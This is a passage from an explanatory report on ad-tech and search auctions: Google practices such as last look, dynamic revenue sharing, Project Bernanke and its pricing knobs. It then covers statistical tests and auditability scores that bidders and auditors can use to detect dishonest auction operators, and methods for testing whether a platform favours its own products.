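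Comparing last look with an auction in which nobody sees the other's bid is more revealing than taking the outside bid as given and asking whether AdX would top it, as both sides did. Suppose again that there are two bidders, one on AdX and a rival on another exchange, and that each one's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a sealed first-price auction, as before, each bids half his value and the website earns 1/3 on average. With last look, the AdX bidder matches the rival's bid b whenever his own value is higher, so the rival wins with probability b instead of 2b. The rival still bids half his value, because halving his chance of winning at every bid doesn't change which bid is best. The website now always receives half the rival's value, which is 1/4 on average. Last look therefore costs the website a quarter of its revenue, and the rival wins a quarter of the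 sales instead of half. A second strong bidder on AdX would reduce the website's loss. For example, bids of $4 and $3 on AdX against an outside offer of $2 would bring in $3.

Google estimated that without last look, and with only the runner-up's bid competing against outside offers, Google Ads would lose 30% of its revenue from websites on AdX and DV360 would lose 10%. New bidding software made up the loss when AdX moved to first-price auctions and gave up last look in 2019.

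The industry knew about last look and thought it unfair, as Google's staff acknowledged. But an exchange that lost with a $2 offer couldn't tell whether AdX had used last look in that sale. The European Commission cites the advance information about rivals' best bids as an example of how DFP favoured AdX. Brinkema's ruling also covers first look and last look, and Google (2025) offered in its remedies proposal to accept a ban on rebuilding either.

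From 2016 Google tested open bidding, in which outside exchanges submitted their bids through Google, as an alternative to header bidding. According to AdExchanger's *Thanks to the DOJ we now know what Google really thought*, Google presented open bidding as a better version of header bidding for websites, while the Justice Department called it an attempt to handicap rival exchanges. AdX gave up last look in open bidding earlier than it did elsewhere.

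### Dynamic revenue sharing

AdX's usual 20% fee sometimes prevented a sale. In one of Pal and Lin's examples, an advertiser bids $2 and the website's floor is $1.70. After the fee, the website would receive only $1.60, so there is no sale. Under dynamic revenue sharing, AdX lowers its fee to 15% for this sale, charges the advertiser the full $2 and pays the website $1.70.

| | Floor $1.50, either system | Floor $1.70, fixed fee | Floor $1.70, dynamic fee |
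|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser pays | $1.88 | No sale | $2.00 |
| Website receives | $1.50 | No sale | $1.70 |
| AdX keeps | 20% | No sale | 15% |

When Google discounts its own fee, the website in the last column gains a sale, but the advertiser doesn't get the second-price auction that AdX had promised. AdTech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained* quotes a Google executive, Scott Spencer, who publicly described AdX as "a second price auction" with minimum prices set by the website. In this example, the winner pays his own bid. If he had bid $1.75, he would have won the same ad slot for $1.75, so bidding honestly costs him 25 cents.

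The floor could also be a rival exchange's offer from header bidding. If that offer was $1.70, AdX could see it, cut its fee just enough to beat it, and charge the full fee where it faced less competition. PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by rival exchanges, alleges that Google used dynamic revenue sharing this way to strengthen last look.

Pal and Lin expected the change to bring in about $128 million in revenue while AdX kept 19% on average. To maintain that average, software would switch the discount off at random, and more often for websites where it had recently cost AdX too much. If AdX had earned 12% on a website and was blocking the discount in 40% of auctions, the software would start blocking it in about 62%. Two identical bids could therefore have different results because of a random choice that the bidders didn't see.

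The engineers considered that buyers might notice. A buyer who knows about the 20% fee expects to have to bid at least $1.25 to meet a $1 floor, and might wonder why $1.10 was enough. The engineers planned experiments with different ways of showing the floor to buyers.

A proposed second version would have recovered the discounts later. *Dynamic Revenue Sharing (DRS) V2 Proposal*, by Google users mirrokni and renatoppl, gives an example with a bid of $1.25 and a floor of $1.10. AdX charges the buyer $1.10, pays all of it to the website, and records a debt for both the buyer and the website. The buyer owes 27.5 cents, the difference between $1.10 and the $1.375 he would have paid with the full fee. In a later auction where the buyer would otherwise pay $2, AdX could charge him up to $2.20 and subtract the extra 20 cents from his debt.

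The buyer would probably assume that a rival had bid more. In simulations, the second version added at least 53% more to profit than the first. Mirrokni and renatoppl argued that it would also reduce the reward for bidding low, and they suggested that Google could tell buyers which pricing rule had applied. The document is a proposal and doesn't show that Google launched this version as described.

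### Project Bernanke

Google Ads first held an auction among its own advertisers, then sent the two highest bids to AdX, where the second-highest could set the price. Slides from Google's *AdX summit* (2014) describe Project Bernanke, launched in November 2013, as raising the highest bid and lowering the second-highest while keeping Google's margin.

Leaving out the fees, it could work like this in two auctions:

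1. Google Ads' two highest bids are $10 and $8, and the website's floor is $4. Honestly reported, the second bid makes the price $8. Google Ads suppresses it, so the website receives $4. The winning advertiser still pays $8, and Google Ads puts the remaining $4 into a pool.
2. On another website, Google Ads' highest bid is $6 and an outside buyer bids $10. The outside buyer should win and pay $6. Google Ads raises its bid to $12 and wins at $10. It charges its advertiser $6 and takes the missing $4 from the pool.

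Pal and Lin use the second pair of numbers in their own example, where the advertiser pays $6 and the website receives $10. The websites receive a total of $14 from the two auctions with or without Bernanke, but with it Google Ads wins both auctions instead of one. The outside buyer loses an ad worth $10 to him that he should have got for $6, and the money for this comes from the first website, which loses half its revenue.

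Vickrey had worried that the top bidder might pay the runner-up not to bid. Google Ads could withhold the second-highest bid among its own advertisers without asking the advertiser who made it, and it kept control of the money saved.

Everyone in the example sees a plausible result. The first advertiser pays the second-highest bid, as promised. The first website receives its floor and can assume that only one bidder wanted the space. The outside buyer did lose to a higher bid, although no advertiser had offered $12. AdX followed its second-price rule, but applied it to bids that Google Ads had changed.

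The best argument for Bernanke is that, by Google's figures, payments to websites rose by 8.8%, as did the number of ad spaces filled, while revenue rose by 6.5%. But an average can hide losses for some websites. According to a passage apparently from the Justice Department's complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Google manipulates its fees to keep more high value impressions*, Google directed the benefits to important websites and away from those it thought unlikely to switch to another ad server. Google's slides document the launch and the mechanism, but the claim that Bernanke deceived customers and harmed competition comes from the plaintiffs.

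Bernanke became public through a lawsuit that a group of states led by Texas filed in December 2020. The complaint was heavily redacted until a judge unsealed much of it the following October. AdExchanger's *More details revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue* adds that a later version of the complaint described Google using information from websites' ad servers to help its own buying tools. If that is right, Google Ads had an odd bidding strategy and also used information that websites had given Google in confidence.

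### Project Poirot and the unified pricing rules

Project Poirot was supposed to detect which other exchanges charged more than the second price, and to lower the bids that DV360 sent them on advertisers' behalf. Google's case for this is easy to understand after Digiday's report on deceptive floors. Advertisers had asked DV360 to buy ads, and they gained nothing from paying an exchange more than necessary.

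PubMatic and the other plaintiffs allege that Google used Poirot to thwart header bidding. Suppose an advertiser would pay $5, and DV360 bids $5 on AdX but only $3.50 on a rival exchange that charges winners their full bids. The rival can offer the website at most $3.50 from this advertiser. With last look, AdX takes the sale at that price. The advertiser saves up to $1.50, the website loses the same amount, and the rival exchange loses the sale. If the rival instead runs an honest second-price auction, the lower bid saves the advertiser nothing, and the advertiser loses some ad slots it wanted.

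To check whether DV360 had lowered a bid for a good reason, an advertiser would need to know how the exchange actually priced its ads. A rival exchange would see DV360's bids fall but couldn't tell from this whether advertisers had lost interest. The European Commission's second finding covers how Google Ads and DV360 placed bids. Its main example is that Google Ads avoided competing exchanges and bid mostly on AdX. The Commission's summary doesn't mention Poirot by name.

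Google openly introduced unified pricing rules with its first-price auction in 2019. The rules stopped websites from setting a higher price floor for Google's exchange or buying tools than for others. Before this, a website could set a floor of $3 for Google's buyers and $2 for everyone else. If a Google Ads advertiser was willing to pay $4 and the best outside offer was $2.20, the website got at least $3. With a floor of $2 for everyone, Google Ads can win with a bid of $2.30.

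Equal floors removed the handicap that Google's managers had worried about in 2017, but they also took away the unequal floors that websites had used to bargain with their largest source of bids. Ravi testified that practices such as this seemed "designed to advantage Google's own products over others". Google's lawyers replied that the pricing rules were the only disputed practice still in use. Brinkema's ruling covers those rules, and Google has offered to give them up.

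### The pricing knobs in Google Search

On its own search page, Google is both the operator and the seller. Advertisers bid for text ads above the results and pay only when someone clicks. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), written by Judge Amit Mehta, describes this auction as second-price with modifications. Google ranks the ads by a score,

LTV = bid × pCTR − β,

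where pCTR is the predicted chance of a click and β is an adjustment for the ad's effect on people's future interest in ads. Google could raise prices with three "pricing knobs", all of which act on this auction.

**Squashing** raises the runner-up's predicted chance of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 and has a 20% chance of a click, and another bids $4 and has a 10% chance. Leaving out β, their scores are 1.00 and 0.40. The first advertiser needs a bid of only $2 to match the second's score, because 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, so it pays about $2 per click. If Google raises the runner-up's chance to 15%, the runner-up's score becomes 0.60 and the winner pays $3 for the same place. A larger increase could make the runner-up win.

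Under **format pricing**, Google charges advertisers for extra lines of text and links in their ads. These were free until 2017, when Google began charging more for ads that included them. Staff wrote that they had "no way to say what formats should cost", and settled on the prices that would bring in the most long-term revenue.

Randomised second pricing, which replaced format pricing in 2019, sometimes swaps the scores of the top two ads, so an advertiser has to outscore the runner-up by a wide margin to be sure of the top place. If Google swapped only scores within a factor of two, the first advertiser would have to bid $6 instead of $5 to reach a score of 1.20, twice the runner-up's 0.60. Google's actual setting in February 2020 was about 3.7, which Mehta took to mean that the top bidder had to bid 370% more than the runner-up. Advertisers couldn't opt out.

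Google told the court that squashing was meant to keep a few large advertisers from winning every auction, but Mehta found that the records didn't support this. After squashing, Google showed the same ads on about 95% of queries, and internally it called the result "desirable" when prices per click rose. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement*, another Google executive, Adam Juda, testified that his team looked for "more fair prices", which were higher than the old ones.

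Mehta ruled against the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. He treated the price rises as evidence of Google's monopoly power in text ads, but did not rule that the knobs were illegal in themselves.

### Price rises small enough to pass as noise

Google tested how much more advertisers would pay before it raised prices for everyone. The District Court lists these experiments, among others:

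| Experiment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma Yellow, 2017 | Much higher format prices for 15% of advertisers, for six weeks | Half of the initial revenue gain lasted |
| Kabocha, 2017 | Squashing | About half of the gain lasted |
| AION, early 2018 | 15% increase in format pricing, followed for six months | About half of the gain lasted |
| Potiron, June 2018 | More finely tuned squashing | About half of the gain lasted |
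| Tests before the 2019 launch | Randomised second pricing | Top-place click prices rose 5.91% on computers and tablets and 4.85% on phones, with 40% to 50% expected to last |

Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, explained that when Google raised prices by 10%, its revenue rose by only 5% because advertisers bought somewhat less. The increase was still profitable. Format pricing accounted for about 20% of Google's text-ad revenue per thousand searches by the time randomised pricing replaced it.

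Google staff also worked out how much they could raise prices before advertisers noticed. Prices per click already varied from week to week, and half of advertisers, weighted by spending, saw changes of 10% or more, according to the Department of Justice's slides. In one document, Google called a 10% increase "safe" because it fell within this usual variation. In another, it noted that it had launched increases of 15% "and heard nothing". Google planned to spread a larger 2020 increase, on searches for particular websites, over 18 months. It said this would give advertisers time to respond rationally, and it would also let Google stop early if something went wrong.

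Google had considered telling advertisers about an experiment. According to one document, they might then try to "game us and convince us to abandon the experiment", whereas uninformed advertisers would react more naturally. That is a reasonable argument for keeping participants in a short test uninformed, but a poor one for keeping customers uninformed about the prices that follow. In Mehta's account, Google did not separate the two kinds of secrecy.

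The approach largely hid Google's role in rising prices. Advertisers could tell that prices were going up, but when Google studied how they explained such changes, 85% of the explanations pointed to the advertisers themselves, competitors or the season. Joshua Lowcock, an advertising executive, told the court that buyers know the price they paid but have "no true visibility" into how Google arrived at it.

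Google also reduced what advertisers could see about their purchases. Until 2020, its reports listed every search on which someone had clicked an advertiser's ad. After that, a search appeared only if it had at least 50 views a day from users with cookies, and Google didn't tell advertisers the threshold. At JPMorgan Chase, the share of search terms missing from the reports rose from about 5% to 20%. Google gave privacy as the reason, but Judge Mehta thought the company's internal records made that explanation suspect.

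Broader keyword matching also made prices harder to follow. When Google began matching ads to misspelled searches, advertisers that accounted for about 25% of revenue opted out. Google removed the opt-out in 2014 and later extended matching to synonyms and implied meanings. Each extension put more advertisers into the same auctions and pushed prices up. Advertisers could still exclude specific searches, but they had to think of them first, and the shorter reports made that harder.

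### Broken rules, vague rules and safe deviations

The table applies Akbarpour and Li's idea of a safe deviation to each practice, taking the allegations about Bernanke and Poirot at face value.

| Practice | Relation to the announced rule | Innocent explanation available to those who lost |
|---|---|---|
| First look | Followed a known rule that favoured AdX | None needed |
| Last look | Used a gap: no clear rule on who could see outside offers | Someone on AdX bid more |
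| Dynamic revenue sharing | Broke the second-price rule in the discounted sales | A high floor set the price |
| Bernanke | Kept AdX's rule but changed the advertisers' bids | Nobody else at Google Ads wanted the space |
| Poirot | Used a gap: how a buying tool should bid for its client | Advertisers valued these ads less |
| Unified pricing rules | Changed the rule openly | None needed |
| Squashing | Used a gap: what counts as the quality of an ad | The runner-up got stronger |
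| Format pricing | Added a charge without a stated basis | Competition or the season raised the price |
| Randomised second pricing | Broke the rule if advertisers understood that the highest score wins | A rival got a higher score |

Dynamic revenue sharing comes closest to the textbook case, because AdX had stated its auction format and then charged some winners their own bids. It was not perfectly safe from detection, since a buyer who knew the floor and the usual fee could have noticed a sale that should have been impossible under them. Bernanke was harder to detect. It would have broken a rule requiring Google Ads to pass on its advertisers' bids unchanged, but describing AdX as a second-price auction did not commit Google to such a rule.

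It is hard to say whether squashing departed from what advertisers were told. They knew that the quality of their ads affected the price, but Google decided how to measure quality and could change the measure at any time. If Google had promised to use its best prediction of the click rate, deliberately raising the runner-up's predicted rate would have broken that promise. The actual rule was vaguer and gave advertisers no specific commitment to hold Google to.

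In display advertising, evidence of a deviation often existed, but nobody outside Google held all of it. In the first Bernanke auction, the advertiser's invoice showed $8 and the website's statement showed $4. The usual fees can't explain a gap that large, so the advertiser and the website could have exposed the deviation by comparing their records for the same ad. A search advertiser has no outside website to compare records with, because Google owns the page and keeps the only other copy of the record.

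## Testing an auction from the bidder's side

A bidder can experiment with its own bids even if it has nobody to compare records with. It knows what it bid, which auctions it won and what it paid. If it takes part in thousands of auctions, it has enough data to check the main promise of a second-price auction, that the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. The answer is useful even to a bidder that doesn't plan to complain. Wilson (2018), in *Questioning Second-Price Auctions in Ad Tech*, explains that the data scientists at the advertising company AdRoll need to know the auction type to decide what to bid.

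### Flipping a coin between two bids

Suppose an advertiser's software flips a coin before each auction and bids either $3 or $3.60 per thousand views. Under an honest second-price rule with a fixed reserve, only the reserve and the rivals' bids determine the price, so an ad space that costs $2.10 with the lower bid also costs $2.10 with the higher one. The advertiser counts only wins at prices below $3, which should make up the same share of auctions in both groups, apart from chance.

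Comparing the average prices paid would be misleading. If the price to beat is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10, a bid of $3 wins 30% of the auctions at an average price of $1.50, and a bid of $3.60 wins 36% at an average of $1.80. The average price rises by 20%, exactly as much as the bid, even though the operator is honest, because the higher bid also wins some more expensive ad space. In both groups, the bidder wins 30% of the auctions at prices below $3.

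If an exchange sets the floor at 95% of the highest bid after the bids arrive, as in the 2017 Digiday report, a winner who bid $3 pays at least $2.85 and one who bid $3.60 pays at least $3.42. The $3.60 group no longer includes wins priced below $3, and a few dozen auctions are enough to show this.

An exchange that uses the trick in only one auction out of twenty is much harder to catch. It removes one in twenty of the cheap wins from the group with the higher bid, so their share falls from 30% to 28.5%. The number of auctions needed in each group is roughly

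n = 15.7 × p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the share of auctions won below the lower bid and d is the gap between the groups. The factor of 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the test a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p = 0.30 and d = 0.015, the advertiser needs about 14,600 auctions per group.

| Cheap wins that disappear | Gap | Auctions per group |
|---|---|---|
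| 1 in 5 | 6 points | 900 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 points | 3,700 |
| 1 in 20 | 1.5 points | 14,600 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.6 points | 91,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 points | 366,000 |

If the deviation is half as frequent, the test needs four times as many auctions. The test is affordable in display advertising, where each auction sells a single view. In the example, the advertiser buys about $16 worth of ads across both groups of 14,600 auctions. The advertiser should use its true value as the higher bid, so that it never pays more than an ad is worth to it.

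Counting wins is a poor way to catch an operator that takes a little in every auction. Suppose the exchange adds 10% of the gap between the honest price and the winner's bid. In the $3.60 group, this pushes a price above $3 only if the honest price was above $2.93, so the count changes very little and the test needs about 74,000 auctions per group. A better test is to record how far each price was below $3, with zero for all other auctions, and compare the groups' averages. These should also be equal under honest rules, and about 27,000 auctions per group are enough to detect the same deviation.

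In a first-price auction, a bidder can use the coin flip to check the lowest winning bid that Google promised to report to buyers. If reports to the $3 group put that minimum between $3 and $3.60 in 6% of auctions, the $3.60 group should win 6 percentage points more often. An affiliate with last look would beat $3 with $3.01 and $3.60 with $3.61. The reports would then suggest that slightly higher bids would have won, but the higher bids would still lose.

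### Whether past bids come back as reserve prices

Both groups face the same reserve, so the coin flip can't detect an operator that uses this week's bids to set next week's reserve. Lahaie and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, developed experiments for this, and found that several natural designs don't work. ("Incentive-compatible" is economists' usual term for rules that make honest bidding the best choice.)

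One flawed test adds a fixed amount to every bid. Suppose half of a bidder's bids are $1 and half are $3, and he has no rivals. The seller's best reserve is $3, which brings in $1.50 on average, compared with $1 from a reserve of $1. If the bidder adds $1.50 to every bid, the bids become $2.50 and $4.50, and the best reserve falls to $2.50. Because higher bids led to a lower reserve, the bidder might conclude that the seller isn't using his bids against him. Multiplying every bid by the same factor avoids this problem, because it multiplies the best reserve by that factor too.

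Another flawed design varies bids at random from one auction to the next. If the seller calculates one reserve per website, this mixes high and low bids on the same website, so the test can't show whether the seller uses the bids to set the reserve. The bidder has to raise or lower all its bids on a website together and compare websites. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, add that the seller's use of bids is harder to detect if other business rules also limit the reserve.

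In *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Deng and Lahaie (2019) designed a test that a single advertiser can run. On the first day, the advertiser multiplies its bids on each website by a separate random factor, and afterwards it bids normally. If its later profits are lower on the websites where it bid high, the seller is probably using past bids to raise reserve prices. If they are higher there, the seller may be shutting out low bidders.

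They tried this on more than 20 million auctions from a week of Google's exchange records, focusing on one large advertiser. They replayed real bids under invented rules, so the results show what the test can detect, not how Google ran its auctions. Varying bids by up to 20% in either direction revealed reserve prices based on past bids under every mixture of second-price and first-price rules except pure first price. This cost the advertiser between 3% and 3.5% of its profit on the first day. Variations of up to 10% cost only about 1% but missed some cases, while variations of up to 40% cost nearly 13%. Rules that responded more slowly to past bids were harder to detect. In a second simulation, variations of 20% detected rules that took two days to respond, but rules that took four days required 40%.

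### Scoring how honest an auction is

Deng, Lahaie, Mirrokni and colleagues (2020), in *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility*, turned such experiments into a score. For a bid x, let u(x) be the average of x minus the price, counting lost auctions as zero. If w is the share of auctions won with a bid of b, the score with changes of 1% is

[u(1.01b) − u(0.99b)] / (0.02 × b × w).

In the example with a bid of $3 and honest second-price rules, u rises from 0.441 to 0.459 and b × w is 0.9, so the score is 0.018/0.018 = 1. In a first-price auction, the winner always pays x, so u and the score are always zero. An auction that secretly charges one winner in five his full bid scores 0.8.

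Deng and colleagues used over five million auction records from Google's exchange to simulate a second-price auction whose reserves maximised revenue given the previous day's bids. It also scored 0.8, so by this measure, reusing bids to set reserves distorts bidding as much as charging a fifth of the winners their full bids. The score is more useful to an operator or auditor than to a bidder, because it shows whether a bidder would gain by bidding slightly less, but not how much less to bid. *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (2021) uses a metric of this kind to design reserves that raise revenue without giving bidders too much reason to lower their bids.

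Bidders may prefer a figure in money. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, measure regret, meaning the most that a bidder with value v could gain on average by bidding something other than v:

regret(v) = max over b of E[u(v, b) − u(v, v)].

Here u(v, b) is the profit of a bidder who values the object at v and bids b. In the example, an advertiser with a value of $3 has zero regret under honest second-price rules. If the exchange sets the floor at half the highest bid, the advertiser's best bid is $2.40, and its regret, the gain from bidding that instead of $3, is 2.25 cents per thousand auctions. In a first-price auction, its best bid is $1.50 and its regret is 22.5 cents per thousand auctions.

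Feng and colleagues divide each day's auctions into blocks so that a bidder can look for the best bid without trying every option equally often. The bidder bids its true value in one block and tries the most promising alternatives in the others, giving extra weight to bids it has rarely tried. In simulated search-ad auctions, this worked better than choosing test bids at random.

An operator can run similar checks on its own records at almost no cost. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) describes replaying 1,000 auctions with each ad's bid multiplied by each of ten factors from 0.2 to 2, to check that raising a bid never makes an ad lose its place in the final auction.

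### Comparing receipts

A bidder's own experiments can show that something is wrong with the price, but not who received the money. The study behind the 95% floors needed records from both a buying platform and an exchange. According to Adalytics, a firm that analyses advertising data, The Guardian avoided this problem in 2016 by buying its own ad space. In some instances only 30% of the money came back to the newspaper, and the rest went to intermediaries. This doesn't prove that any of them broke a rule, since many contracts allow large fees.

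To a bidder, an undisclosed fee can look just like a false second price. According to Reinhold, some exchanges add an undisclosed percentage to the second-highest bid. Digiday's *‘We just did the math’* reports that exchanges and similar platforms take their cut, unseen by buyers, before the bid reaches the website. A fee that changes from sale to sale is even harder to check. Digiday's *‘Variable fees’ complicate programmatic transparency push* describes the publisher Dotdash, which kept to flat fees so that it could tell buyers what it paid.

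The stated floor may be unreliable too. AdMonsters' *When the Floor Isn't the Floor* reports a dispute about whether the floor shown to bidders must be the lowest price the website would accept. A bidder can test the stated floor by occasionally bidding just below it, and if one of those bids wins, the real floor was lower.

Two bidders can expose a false price after a single auction if their receipts show how their bids ranked. Suppose the operator charges 99 dollars to the collector who bid 100 for the stamp, though the runner-up bid only 60. If the receipts show only bids and prices, the operator can claim that the third collector bid 99. But if the winner's receipt reads "you pay the second-highest bid, 99" and the runner-up's reads "your bid of 60 was second", one of the receipts must be false. Bidders should therefore ask for receipts that state their rank and identify the auction.

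If bidders aren't told their ranks, two regular rivals can compare their records from many auctions. Leaving out fees, if one of them wins at $2.20 while the other's valid bid of $2.50 loses, the operator has broken the second-price rule, because the winner should have paid at least $2.50. Overcharging takes more auctions to detect. Whenever the loser was the runner-up and bid above the reserve, the winner's price should equal the loser's bid. If the two almost never match in thousands of auctions, the operator has to claim that another bid or the reserve fell between the rivals' bids nearly every time.

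Advertisers should also check that they aren't bidding against themselves. An advertising executive told Digiday that a buyer that uses several buying platforms could be both the winner and the runner-up, and so raise the price it pays.

### How many participants have to share what they know

Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, give each set of rules a score for how many participants must share information to detect a deviation. A group detects a false outcome if what its members reported and received could not have occurred together under the rules, whatever everyone else reported. The score is

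max over θ and ω ≠ φ(θ) of min{size of I : group I detects ω},

where θ is the list of everyone's reports, φ(θ) is the correct outcome and ω is a false one. In other words, it is the size of the smallest group that can detect the best-hidden deviation. Unlike Akbarpour and Li's test, it ignores whether the operator would profit, so it also covers honest mistakes.

| Rules | Participants needed |
|---|---|
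| First-price auction | 2 |
| All-pay auction | 2 |
| Serial dictatorship: applicants choose in a known order | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance: schools first admit those who ranked them first, then second, and so on | 2 |
| Majority vote | Just over half |
| Second-price auction | All |
| Deferred acceptance: schools hold places provisionally until nobody has a better claim | All |
| Top trading cycles: applicants trade their claims to places | All |

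In a first-price auction, the winner can detect a wrong price alone, because it should equal their own bid. A highest bidder who was wrongly rejected needs only the false winner's receipt. In a second-price auction, bidders can prove the price false only if all of them compare receipts, because, as in the stamp example, any missing bidder could have made the bid reported as second-highest. Receipts that state ranks make cheating easier to detect because they give participants information they don't have in the model.

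The figures for school places, including the one for top trading cycles, also appear in a short companion paper, Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Auditability in School Choice*. An example shows why deferred acceptance does so badly. Ann's favourite is School 1, Bob's is School 2 and Carol's is School 3. Each school has one place, so everyone should get their favourite. Ann has the lowest priority at School 1 and Bob the highest, and at School 2 it is the other way round. Now the operator swaps Ann and Bob. They can complain, but the operator has an innocent explanation:

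1. Carol applied to School 1 first and took Ann's place.
2. Ann then applied to School 2 and took Bob's place.
3. Bob applied to School 1 and took Carol's place, so Carol went to School 3.

Only Carol can say that she never applied to School 1, but she has no reason to suspect anything because she got the school she wanted.

Many American cities replaced immediate acceptance with deferred acceptance, perhaps because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof and parents can rank schools honestly. But they gave up rules that two families can check. The same trade-off arises between first-price and second-price auctions, but serial dictatorship avoids it because it is strategy-proof and also has a score of 2.

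Publishing more information doesn't always help. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) suggests publishing the priority level needed for a place, so that people can check their own results. But Grigoryan and Möller show that checking deferred acceptance still takes every participant, even if the operator publishes these thresholds along with all preferences and assignments, keeping only the priority scores private. In *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in the Allocation of Discrete Resources*, Pycia and Ünver use "auditability" to mean something different, a version of Kenneth Arrow's principle that a choice between two outcomes should depend only on how people rank those two.

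The scores also help an outside auditor who sees only some of the records. Under rules with a score of 2, an auditor who draws a random tenth of the participants has about a 1% chance of including the pair that exposes a particular deviation. If the operator cheats 100 times, against different people each time, the auditor has about a 63% chance of catching it at least once. Under rules where exposing a deviation can take every participant's records, an auditor who misses even one participant will miss a well-chosen deviation.

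Real deviations are often cruder than these worst cases. Grigoryan and Möller cite an audit of more than 18,200 elementary school admissions in Chicago in 2016–17, nearly 6,900 of which failed. Some principals didn't know the rules, and others favoured employees' children. In 2020, an error kept dozens of Boston students from applying to selective schools, and a student's tutor noticed it before the internal auditors did.

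### Why tests fail and what to do about it

If an advertiser bids $3 on Monday and $3.60 on Tuesday, the results may differ only because Tuesday's rivals were stronger. Choosing the bid by coin flip in each auction solves this, because rivals can't know the result before they bid. Tests that vary bids by website or day are more vulnerable to changes in competition, because rivals' software may react to losing more often. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) found that such changes in bidders' behaviour cause unpredictable biases in simple split tests of second-price advertising markets. The tester should start with a trial in which both groups bid the same, to see how large a gap appears anyway. It should also give each group its own budget, so that the higher bids don't use up the money for the lower ones.

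**Rules that vary by bidder.** An operator could overcharge only customers who never complain, so a test that finds no cheating on one advertiser's account is weak evidence about the others. Several bidders can share the cost of test accounts with different spending histories and run the same test on each. If the operator cheats one account in ten, 22 randomly chosen accounts have a 90% chance of including at least one that is cheated.

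An operator's software could easily detect a new account whose bids always differ by exactly 20%, and the operator could then treat that account honestly. To avoid being recognised, testers should vary the size of the change and hide the tests within ordinary campaigns, and shared accounts should buy real ads for long periods before and after a test. If many customers test a small share of their auctions all the time, the operator can't single out a few accounts for honest treatment.

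An auction's contract may forbid bidders from sharing information with each other. Akbarpour and Li note that even the system that matches American doctors with hospitals limits what participants may tell each other. Operators can have good reasons for such rules, because rivals who exchange bids may use them to collude. Bidders should negotiate the right to send their receipts to an independent auditor after the sale. The auditor would report only contradictions, so bidders would never see each other's bids.

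The operator should sign these receipts digitally so that it can't later deny telling one bidder that the second-highest bid was 99 and another that it was 60, although a signature doesn't make either statement true. If every receipt also includes a fingerprint of the full auction record, two bidders can compare fingerprints to check that they were given the same version, without seeing the record. Signed receipts don't expose a fake bidder, because an operator that enters a shill bid of 99 can truthfully tell the collector who bid 60 that he came third.

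An advertiser who takes part in 50 suitable auctions a day needs 584 days to complete two groups of 14,600. Ten such advertisers who combine their results need about two months. Someone who buys one radio licence in a decade has too few auctions to test, and has to rely on receipts or on an auction format that gives the operator no reason to cheat. A bidder who tests 20 honest exchanges at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average, so any test with a suspicious result should be repeated on new auctions before the bidder accuses anyone.

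An operator can also cheat and still pass the coin-flip test. If it invents a rival's bid without looking at the tester's bid, or raises everyone's prices in steps small enough to look like noise, both groups pay the same inflated price.

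## Showing that a platform favours its own products

The coin-flip test works because a second-price rule determines exactly what an honest operator would charge. Search rankings rarely come with a rule that exact. A shop that promises to show the "most relevant" phone chargers first can defend almost any order, because it hasn't said how it weighs price against ratings or delivery time. Self-preferencing means that a platform treats its own products or services better than comparable ones from others. Anyone who wants to prove it must therefore first decide what counts as comparable.

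A platform's software can favour the platform's own products without anyone programming it to, just as it can overcharge. Suppose a shop earns $6 on each of its own $15 chargers, and a 15% commission, or $2.25, on each outside charger at the same price. Software that ranks products by expected profit will put the shop's charger first as long as it is more than 37.5% as likely to sell as the outside one. This happens even if the software has no data on who owns each product, because the shop earns more from each sale of its own charger.

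### Three ways to test a ranking

**Comparing products of equal observed quality.** The investigator collects many search results, records each product's position and visible features, and estimates an equation such as

position = a + b × own + c × price + d × rating + e × delivery time,

where "own" is 1 for the platform's products and 0 for all others. Position 1 is the top, so a negative b means that the platform's products rank higher than others that look equally good. The method works with public data, but it assumes that the investigator has recorded everything that matters to shoppers. Waldfogel (2024) warns that it may not be convincing, because a platform's brands may have important characteristics that the investigator can't observe.

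**Outcome tests** check for bias by comparing how products perform after the platform has ranked them. In their study of the music industry, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel consider a platform biased against a type of product if that type is more successful than others the platform had rated equally. By the same test, a shop has ranked its own products too high if they sell worse than outside products in the same position. The investigator needs sales data, which platforms rarely publish, and has to assume that a given position helps every product equally.

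An investigator can hide the platform's products or change their position in a random half of searches, then compare what people buy with and without the change. The platform can run this experiment easily, but an outsider needs the platform's cooperation or software that alters the page in the shopper's own browser.

Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, argues that outcome measures make the right comparison when researchers can estimate what would have happened under other rankings. These measures show whether the platform would give an outside product the same position as its own if both had the same features and shoppers liked them equally.

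### Two chargers

Suppose the shop's charger and an outside charger both cost $15, have 4.5 stars and arrive the next day. The shop's charger is in position 2 and the outside one is in position 6. Out of 100 shoppers, 50 look at position 2 and 20 look at position 6. Outside products in position 2 sell 6 units per 100 similar searches.

The table shows two possibilities. In one, 12% of the people who look at the shop's charger buy it, compared with 8% for the outside charger. In the other, these figures are reversed.

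| Per 100 searches | Shoppers prefer the shop's charger | Shoppers prefer the outside charger |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's lead over an equally good-looking product | 4 places | 4 places |
| Sales of the shop's charger in position 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Usual sales of outside products in position 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Sales of both chargers in the present order | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Sales of both chargers after swapping them | 6.4 | 7.6 |

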